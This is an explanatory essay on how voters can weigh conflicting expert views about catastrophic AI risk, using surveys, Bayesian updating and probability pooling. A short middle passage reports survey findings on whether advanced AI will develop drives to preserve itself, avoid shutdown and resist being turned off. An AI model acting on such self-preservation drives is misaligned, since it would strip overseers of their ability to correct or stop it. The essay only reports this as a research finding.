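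The 3 percent figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues read 3,718 replies and gave each one up to three labels. The 3 percent covers only replies labeled "existential risk". Other labels covered alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer in the last group was "Eventual disempowerment of humans", which would have counted as a catastrophe in the 2023 survey if it was severe and permanent. The five labels together cover at most 12 percent of replies, since some replies had more than one label. That is still a small minority, but "one in eight" in a headline would have left a different impression from "3 percent".

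The London team announced the result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continued "Our survey suggests not". The result doesn't show this, because people can be concerned about a risk that isn't their greatest worry. In Field's survey, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 121 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, which is a coherent view.

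### The argument over wording

Critics think the 2023 survey produced much of the concern it found. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They also object to treating researchers as if they can see the future, because asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

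Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Her team offered participants payment and revealed little in the invitation about the survey's content, so that it wouldn't attract only people already worried about extinction. Someone like Dietterich could still look at the questions and leave, but this approach answers the charge that only worried people signed up.

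The survey's results show that wording matters a lot. When Grace's team asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. A consistent person couldn't give the narrower possibility a higher probability, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the same outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the answers are rough.

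Even so, this much imprecision doesn't make the 5 percent figure negligible. Many people would still be alarmed if the true figure for typical researchers were 2 percent. The stronger objection is that researchers may have no settled belief that any wording of the question could reveal. In that case, 5 percent is an answer they make up when asked, and it shouldn't carry much weight.

The open question in the London survey, "What one thing most worries you", also has problems. It allows only one answer, so it can't detect a serious second worry, and it doesn't measure how likely respondents think their worry is to come true. The people who ran the survey aren't neutral either. They argue that policymakers should concentrate on harms the public already cares about "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their question is good for learning what worries researchers most, but finding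 out how likely researchers think a catastrophe is requires asking them directly, despite the difficulties of doing so.

### How likely and how soon

Some of the disagreement about probability is really about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2 percent and 10 percent. Suppose someone accepts both figures, and treats these as the only two possibilities. If p is the chance of rapid progress, then:

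overall risk = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

A person who thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance estimates the overall risk at 2.8 percent, and one who thinks it has a 90 percent chance estimates it at 9.2 percent. The second estimate is more than three times the first, even though the two people agree completely about how dangerous AI would be with or without rapid progress.

Speed can't explain the gap between LeCun's zero and Irving's 50 percent, since both figures fall outside the range this formula can produce. People this far apart disagree about what advanced AI would be like. Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves, and they think talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see it as more like a new species, and they expect sufficiently advanced systems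 to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

His two groups of respondents disagreed more about whether AI can be turned off than about whether it will develop self-preservation drives. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.7 on whether such drives will emerge, and academics 3.4. On whether "we can always just turn off our AIs", safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. This suggests that the groups disagree more about whether AI could successfully resist being turned off than about whether it would try. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

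Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that better explanations might help. He may be right, but people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their doubts may be why they know so little about AI safety. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

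In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists on the panel told the Forecasting Research Institute that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. Their main disagreement seems instead to be about how governments would respond, a political question on which computer scientists have no special authority. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident of this.

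Forecasts of timing are even more sensitive to wording than forecasts of extinction. In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The typical researcher gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two milestones sound almost identical.

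The debate in 2026 is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and found that those inside the leading companies often believed in it, while those outside were often sceptical. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the same split. People inside the companies can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have a stake in the technology's success.

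People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though slightly. This also counts against older expert opinion. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, described by O’Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board.

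Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will advance can still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improvement would turn out. If so, a good record of predicting what AI can do next year is little evidence that someone can predict what will happen once AI is designing new AI systems.

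### Which harms come first

Most researchers are neither doomsayers nor enthusiasts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 percent, expected both high risks and high benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. Someone can believe this and still think extinction is possible.

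Experts and superforecasters broadly agree that AI will probably do serious damage of some kind. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent. The most commonly expected event was a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. LeCun could accept that forecast without changing his mind about extinction.

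Experts can also worry about more than one category of harm. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to question 272 experts in three anonymous rounds. MIT Sloan reports that these experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels people normally tolerate. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts were also concerned about false information, fraud and overreliance on AI.

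Money and political attention are limited, so experts also disagree about which AI harms should take priority, and part of that dispute is about values. One person gives great weight to the generations who would never be born after an extinction. Another thinks it is wrong to neglect people whom biased software is harming today to prevent a danger that may never arrive. They could agree on every probability and still rank the harms differently, so a voter can't settle the ranking by consulting a survey of experts.

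Worries about AI also vary with beliefs about what it can become. In the London survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Five percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of those who disagreed.

### What experts want governments to do

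O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting very powerful AI therefore goes with both more worry about extinction and more eagerness to develop it quickly, so a voter can't infer which policies an expert supports from his opinion of the technology.

Prominent researchers have signed public statements with quite different demands. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but named no policy. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

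The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is less than a ban. They want governments and companies to be able to slow down together, because no company or country will do so alone. The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the total reached 1,386 by 19 September. In a copy of the list saved on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names from the public (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

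The signatories gave different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, and an Anthropic employee cited the liberties of the free world. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign for Weidinger's reason or the Anthropic employee's. But all the signatories work at frontier companies, which might profit from rules that bind their rivals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between those companies and their critics would be.

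Experts who disagree about AI's future still agree on some points. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with several forecasters who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. The two groups still disagreed about where AI was heading, but they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that companies should be more open about their systems, and that governments need the staff and skills to follow what the companies are doing. A Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that they were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that the foreign policy specialists who responded disagreed about almost everything except that governments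 are failing to keep up.

Experts agree less about whether to slow down now. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported on 7 November favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That figure combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a halt, and these two groups would vote differently on most bills. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September, executives and researchers at AI companies urged governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. Outside experts questioned the idea of a slowdown in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and China called it a "Cold War tactic".

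Even people who want the tools for a slowdown may disagree about when to use them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the July statement but warned in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A voter considering a law that makes companies disclose their safety tests can find supporters among both alarmed and sceptical experts. But experts are divided over whether to halt development next year, so on that question she still has to choose between them.

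## What a listener can learn from two opposing cues

When one expert warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and another says it won't, how far a voter should change her mind depends on what she thought beforehand and on how readily each expert would have said the same thing if it were false. She can't conclude from the disagreement alone that the two opinions cancel out, or that the chance of a catastrophe is about fifty-fifty.

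### How far a statement should move her

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1, and 20 percent is odds of 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

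Take the claim that a new AI system is dangerous, and a voter who starts with even odds. One expert warns about 80 percent of dangerous systems but also about 30 percent of safe ones, so his warning has a ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. A second expert calls 70 percent of safe systems safe, but says the same of 40 percent of dangerous ones, so his reassurance has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. If she hears the warning and the reassurance:

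1 × 2.67 × 0.57 ≈ 1.52

Odds of 1.52 correspond to a probability of about 60 percent. The warning outweighs the reassurance because the first expert misses fewer dangerous systems. If the two experts swapped verdicts, her probability would be 36 percent.

Two statements cancel exactly when their ratios multiply to 1, as 2.67 and 0.375 do. After hearing both experts, the voter then returns to her original estimate of the danger's probability, whether that was 1 percent or 30 percent. She ends at 50 percent only if she began there.

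### Advisers who lean one way

Many speakers are predictable. Suppose an adviser calls 90 percent of safe systems safe, but also 80 percent of dangerous ones. A listener starts out thinking a system has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If he calls it safe, she should lower her estimate only to 47 percent, because he is almost as likely to say that about a dangerous system as about a safe one (a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89). If he calls it dangerous, she should raise her estimate to 67 percent, because he is twice as likely to say that about a dangerous system as about a safe one (0.2/0.1).

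He says "safe" 85 percent of the time, so the frequent small drops and rare large rises must average out to no change. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the same point about car advertisements. Anyone who expects to like a car more after watching an advertisement for it is making a mistake, because she could have raised her opinion already. The more predictable a message is, the less it should change a listener's opinion.

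A ratio of 2 is still modest. A neutral adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, whether a system is dangerous or safe, gives warnings with a ratio of 4. But a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, as in Calvert's 1985 model, because advice is worth having only if it might change a decision. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous and will block it only if that rises above 50 percent. A warning from the neutral adviser raises her estimate to 31 percent, so she would approve the system whatever he said. If she instead asks an enthusiast who condemns 40 percent of dangerous systems but only 1 percent of safe ones, his warning has a ratio of 40 and raises her estimate to 82 percent. He misses more than half of the dangerous systems, but he is the only one of the two worth consulting because his warning would lead her to block the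 system.

His warning is powerful because he almost never gives it about a safe system. Bias alone doesn't make a warning powerful, as the adviser with the ratio of 2 shows. Calvert also found that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational person should mostly consult sources that share her leanings, even if they are no easier to consult than others. An observer couldn't tell this behavior from closed-mindedness.

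In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) built on Calvert's model by letting the adviser choose his words strategically. Their results show which biases are useful. Suppose a project's hidden merit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and a minister adds 2 points because the project suits her supporters. Without advice she would go ahead. An adviser knows the hidden merit but dislikes the project by 7 points, so he objects whenever the merit is 7 or less, which happens 85 percent of the time. The average merit when he objects is −1.5. Her 2 points raise that to 0.5, so she ignores him. If he disliked the project by only 4 points, the average merit when he objected would be −3, and she would drop the project.

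The listener favors the project by 2 points, and her best adviser favors it by the same amount, because he objects only when she would object if she knew the facts. The useful bias is therefore one the listener shares. A company that wants to release a model learns little from the objection of a campaigner who opposes every release, but it should worry when its own most enthusiastic engineer objects.

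There is some evidence that voters make this kind of allowance. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements made readers more likely to support the recommended candidate, but that left-leaning papers had less influence than neutral or right-leaning ones when they endorsed a Democrat, as did right-leaning papers when they endorsed a Republican. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders expect to be blamed for mistakes and so have good reason to value an unexpected objection. By the same logic, a warning about AI from Yann LeCun would be much stronger evidence than another from Geoffrey Hinton, and a reassurance from Hinton would be stronger than another from LeCun.

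### When opposed experts reveal the truth

Courts let two biased sides argue in front of a judge, and a public debate between experts might work in the same way. The economics paper *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other. She always gains from consulting the second if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, a single round of statements doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

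That model covers a decision on a single scale, such as how much to spend. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has several dimensions, a listener can usually learn everything two experts know, however strongly their interests conflict with the listener's. Suppose a town has to decide how strong to make a bridge and where to put it. The contractor wants an expensive bridge but doesn't care where it goes. A landowner wants it beside his land but doesn't care how strong it is. If both know the engineering, the town can ask the contractor about the site and the landowner about the strength, and neither has a reason to lie.

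More advisers aren't always better, however. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases she does best to send the loyal adviser away, because his presence would make the other one less truthful.

In all this work, experts know something they might not want to reveal. If the experts on AI risk are honest but don't know the answer, debate can reveal less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives an idea of how much less. For eight weeks in 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by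 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. People with such different starting points can agree completely about new evidence and still give very different estimates of the risk. Evidence that multiplied everyone's odds by ten would raise the worried group's estimate from 20 percent to 71 percent and the sceptics' from 0.12 percent to 1.2 percent.

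The participants in the 2023 trial also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5 percent of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the Delphi study of 272 experts, suggests using adversarial collaboration to resolve disagreements that remained after the study's rounds of questions. The 2023 results aren't encouraging, although the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would persuade them more than theory had.

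### Experts who share the same evidence

A voter who hears ten experts give the same warning should multiply their ten ratios only if the experts' mistakes are independent. In that case, ratios of 2.67 each would turn even odds into odds of about 18,000 to 1. But if nine of the experts are repeating what they read in the tenth's paper, the ten warnings count as one, and her odds should be 2.67 to 1.

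Most real cases are somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation r between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging those of this many independent experts:

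n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Experts consulted | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.3, going from ten experts to a thousand adds only slightly more information than going from one to two. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to be small. AI researchers read the same papers, and many learned what they know about the danger from the same few writers. In the 2023 trial, one of the most informative questions for either side was whether its own peers would change their minds.

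When experts share evidence, hearing that a second expert is also worried can be a reason for a listener to worry less. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses this problem for experts who draw on common information. Suppose two experts have read the same alarming paper, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of danger, and each has also run a private experiment. The first expert's result was worrying (a ratio of 1.5) and the second's was reassuring (0.5). Starting from even odds, the first expert reports odds of 4.5 and the second reports 1.5, so both think danger is more likely than not. A listener who has heard only the first expert should put the probability of danger at 82 percent. After hearing the second, she should lower it to 69 percent, because counting the paper only once gives combined odds of 3 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 2.25.

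A large consensus still has value. If a hundred people check the same argument and none finds a flaw, its reasoning is probably sound. But their agreement can't rule out that the paper they all relied on was wrong.

### Averaging 20 percent and 0.1 percent

Voters more often hear probabilities than verdicts. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and another at 0.1 percent, which is close to where the two groups in the trial finished, the obvious compromise is the ordinary average, about 10 percent. Many forecasters instead average the logarithms of the odds, which for two people is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root:

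√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016

Averaging the log odds gives a probability of about 1.6 percent, less than a sixth of the 10 percent given by an ordinary average. The results differ so much because the two methods measure distance differently. In percentage points, the sceptic's 0.1 percent is almost the same as zero. If the sceptic had said one in a million, the ordinary average would still be 10 percent, but the average of log odds would fall to 0.05 percent.

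Which method is better depends on what the two numbers represent. If the voter is sure that one of the experts is exactly right but has no idea which, the ordinary average is correct, because there is an even chance that the risk is 20 percent or 0.1 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when someone trusts the experts but doesn't know which one to trust. The ordinary average is also right when the two numbers are observed frequencies. If one engineer watched 1,000 rocket launches and saw 200 fail, and another watched a different 1,000 and saw 1 fail, then 201 of 2,000 failed, or about 10 percent.

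Ordinary averaging does badly when two people each know something the other doesn't. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who each see one of two coin tosses. One sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. Between them they know that the result was heads then tails. But in their example each gives that result only a 1 in 3 chance, and so does the ordinary average of their opinions. Geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as averaging log odds, correctly gives it a probability of 1, because each person has ruled out the wrong results that the other still thought possible.

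Pettigrew and Weisberg don't think this settles the matter, since other formulas pass the same test. Also, someone who knew all of her colleague's probabilities could usually work out what he had seen, so she wouldn't need to average anything.

To combine the two estimates using Bayes' rule, a listener needs to know what each expert thought before looking at the evidence, which experts rarely report. If both started at 1 percent and then saw entirely separate evidence, the combined estimate is 2.4 percent. If both started at 10 percent instead, it is 0.2 percent, because the sceptic must then have found very strong evidence of safety.

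Averaging log odds has usually been slightly more accurate on questions that have since been settled. Those questions mostly concerned ordinary events a few months or years away, so this is weak guidance for an unprecedented one. The method also has a problem with extreme estimates, because a single estimate of exactly zero would make the average zero whatever everyone else thought. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as 0 percent.

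Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to asking experts for a single probability. One expert who says 25 percent may have plenty of evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Another may honestly give the same figure with almost no evidence, just 0.1 percent support for catastrophe, 0.3 percent against it and complete ignorance about the remaining 99.6 percent. Lohn recommends also asking, separately, how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. This is a sensible way to find out what an expert knows, but it doesn't tell a voter what to do. In the second case, the evidence gives catastrophe only 0.1 percent support but leaves it 99.7 percent plausible, and almost any policy could look right at some probability between those figures.

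### When a risk is large enough to act on

A voter doesn't always need to choose between the averages. In the simplest decision rule, a precaution is worth taking if:

probability of catastrophe × loss the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution

Dividing the cost by the avoidable loss gives the threshold, the lowest probability at which acting makes sense. A safety law that costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion has a threshold of 1 percent. The estimates of 10 percent and 1.6 percent are both above it, so the law makes sense under either method of averaging. If the law costs $50 billion, the threshold is 5 percent, and the law makes sense only under the method that gives 10 percent.

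How much of the loss a law would prevent matters as much as the probability of the loss. If the $10 billion law would work only half the time, the avoidable loss falls to $500 billion and the threshold doubles to 2 percent, which is enough for the two methods to give different answers. But a rule that costs $500 million and reliably prevents the trillion-dollar loss has a threshold of 0.05 percent. Even the expert who says 0.1 percent should support that rule, so there is no need to average the estimates.

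### Does disagreement itself justify precaution?

Some people argue that if experts can't agree on whether a technology is safe, society should hold back until they do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on both sides of the AI debate, identifies one disagreement as whether precaution is premature or already overdue.

High stakes give the argument some support. At the 1 percent threshold, a voter who thinks one of the two experts is right should back the law if she gives the alarmed one at least a 4.5 percent chance of being right. At the 5 percent threshold, she would need to give him about a 25 percent chance. But the low threshold, rather than the disagreement, justifies backing the law. If the experts disagreed about whether the risk was 0.0005 percent or 0.1 percent, they would be just as far apart in relative terms, and she would have no reason to back it. If they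 agreed on 10 percent, she would have a better reason to back it than their disagreement gives her.

Disagreement can itself also be evidence of danger when experts rarely raise false alarms. Suppose bridge engineers condemn 70 percent of unsafe bridges and only 2 percent of safe ones. If one engineer condemns a bridge and another passes it, a driver who thought there was a 1 percent chance it was unsafe should now think there is about a 10 percent chance. If engineers condemned half of all safe bridges, the same split would make her very slightly less worried. Engineers have inspected many bridges, so someone could look up their record, but there is no such record for warnings about advanced AI.

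The main objection to precaution is that waiting can also do harm. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would delay medical treatments that would have saved a million people. If the pause lowered the chance of everyone dying by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 of the world's eight billion people on average, fewer than the treatments would have saved. If it lowered the chance by a tenth of a point, it would save eight million. The comparison depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, not on the total risk, and experts who agree about the total can disagree about the reduction. Some also think a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. If so, the pause itself carries a catastrophic risk, and a rule of holding back whenever experts disagree would also count against pausing.

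It is also easy to find one alarmed expert. Suppose a field has 300 experts, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly sounding the alarm about something harmless. The chance that at least one of them does so is 95 percent. A voter therefore learns almost nothing from finding such a person, since the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.95, or 1.05. A warning from an expert she picked beforehand would be far stronger evidence. If precautions were taken whenever experts disagreed, any campaign group could trigger them by searching until it found someone worried. Waiting until every expert agreed would let a company block precautions by finding someone calm.

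This objection is weaker against concern about AI in general, because worried researchers are easy to find, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey showed. It is much stronger against a specific prediction, such as a catastrophe by a particular year, because a television producer can nearly always find one guest willing to make it.

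## How a layperson can choose between opposing experts

A voter can use Bayes' rule to weigh two experts if she knows how reliable each one is, but she has to judge their reliability without being an expert herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Experts* (2001), where he called it the novice/2-expert problem. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but a novice has no answers of her own that she trusts. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

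Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two opposing experts: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, outside assessments of their expertise (including university degrees), their interests and biases, and their track records.

He also distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many of the right answers in a field. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and how other researchers interpret it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both experts on AI risk in the weak sense. Since their answers conflict so sharply, they can't both be experts in the strong sense, and perhaps neither is.

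### Can a web search settle it?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with a high school education and a web browser can work out whom to believe about a scientific question. This person first checks whether each speaker has relevant expertise, is honest, and answers critics, and then checks whether the experts who pass agree with each other.

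Anderson tried this on global warming, using only Wikipedia and the first few results of a Google search. She quickly found a survey in which 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. She also found a petition against the theory with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signatories claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. Scientific American had contacted 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science. One was an active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign.

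The search worked because experts had reached a consensus. Where they haven't, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but it doesn't help a voter decide what to do about an AI safety bill. If she abstains, other people decide. Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution with small downsides, so she still needs some idea of how much weight each side deserves.

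Guerrero (2017), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, doubted that tests like these are enough when experts may have different goals from the people they advise. He found online information about individual experts patchy, unreliable and often produced by the experts' own efforts to look good. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up on the problem. That is too strong if the aim is only to rule out cranks and paid advocates, which Anderson's search did well, though choosing between two serious researchers is much harder.

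### Judging the argument from outside

A novice can't check most of the technical claims in a debate, but she can see whether the speakers answer each other. Goldman thought that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Anderson gives the example of a man who says there are no transitional fossils between species. When a palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man simply repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't answered.

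This test catches only the worst offenders. The man would have passed it if he had replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles. Goldman also suggested, more cautiously, that quick and fluent answers may be a sign of knowledge. Guerrero objects that coaches train witnesses, salespeople and politicians to reply confidently to everything, including objections they can't rebut.

The best-known researchers on both sides of the AI debate would pass Anderson's test. In the 2023 trial described earlier, worried and sceptical participants could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed.

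A layperson can follow more of the AI debate than of most expert disputes. Hinton's argument about intelligence and control requires no mathematics, and neither does LeCun's comparison with jet engines. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed mainly about whether governments would act in time, and a voter who follows politics may judge that as well as a computer scientist. Laypeople know more about competition between companies and the behaviour of governments than about neural networks, so their own judgment deserves some weight on those parts of the question, though it is easy to feel confident about familiar subjects.

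### Credentials and the choice of field

Anderson ranks speakers on an eight-level scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists with doctorates in other fields are third from the bottom, and leaders of the field, such as winners of its major prizes, are at the top. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun are all at the top because they shared the Turing Award. The scale gives a voter good reason to prefer any of them to a celebrity or a software salesman, but it doesn't help the voter choose among the three.

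The ranking also depends on which field counts. In machine learning, the three men tie. In the study of how advanced AI could go wrong, many distinguished machine learning researchers are outsiders, and most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with one of the subject's basic ideas. In forecasting, the people at the top may have no training in computer science. Guerrero warns that when outsiders can't tell two subjects apart, a person can use a credential in one as evidence of expertise in the other. A Turing Award is evidence that someone can build neural networks, which is a different skill from predicting their effects on civilisation.

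A layperson who chooses which field's experts to trust may in effect be choosing the answer. Goldman points out that a credential partly certifies that its holder accepts what the people awarding it regard as basic facts. Someone who thinks AI risk is a fantasy is also unlikely to spend five years studying it, so specialists in AI safety will be more worried than average whether or not they are right. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may be reluctant to spend a career making it more powerful, so the people who build AI are not a neutral panel either.

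Head counts have the same problem, and the surveys described earlier gave very different impressions depending on whom they asked and how. Goldman adds that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who adopts 80 percent of his teacher's opinions, whether or not they are true, adds no evidence. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and could fail if, for example, followers choose their teacher carefully. A guru whom a thousand people chose because his earlier predictions came true is more credible than one whom nobody chose, even if all thousand now repeat whatever he says.

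Guerrero proposes a public database of experts' credentials, successes and failures. Journalists and courts could draw names from it at random, which would stop producers from hand-picking their guests. Asking a hundred randomly chosen experts would also show roughly how opinion divides. On AI risk, though, somebody would first have to decide whether to fill the database with engineers, safety researchers or forecasters.

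### Whose interests point which way

Goldman says that if exactly one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice who knows nothing else about them should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap might be partly because companies pay for analyses of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader who knew only who had paid would still be right to discount favourable analyses sponsored by companies.

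Usually both experts have something to gain from being believed. Guerrero notes that besides money, experts want prestige, influence and a reputation for being right, so a voter who learns that both speakers have interests often still can't tell whom to believe. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, who will find this very hard to detect.

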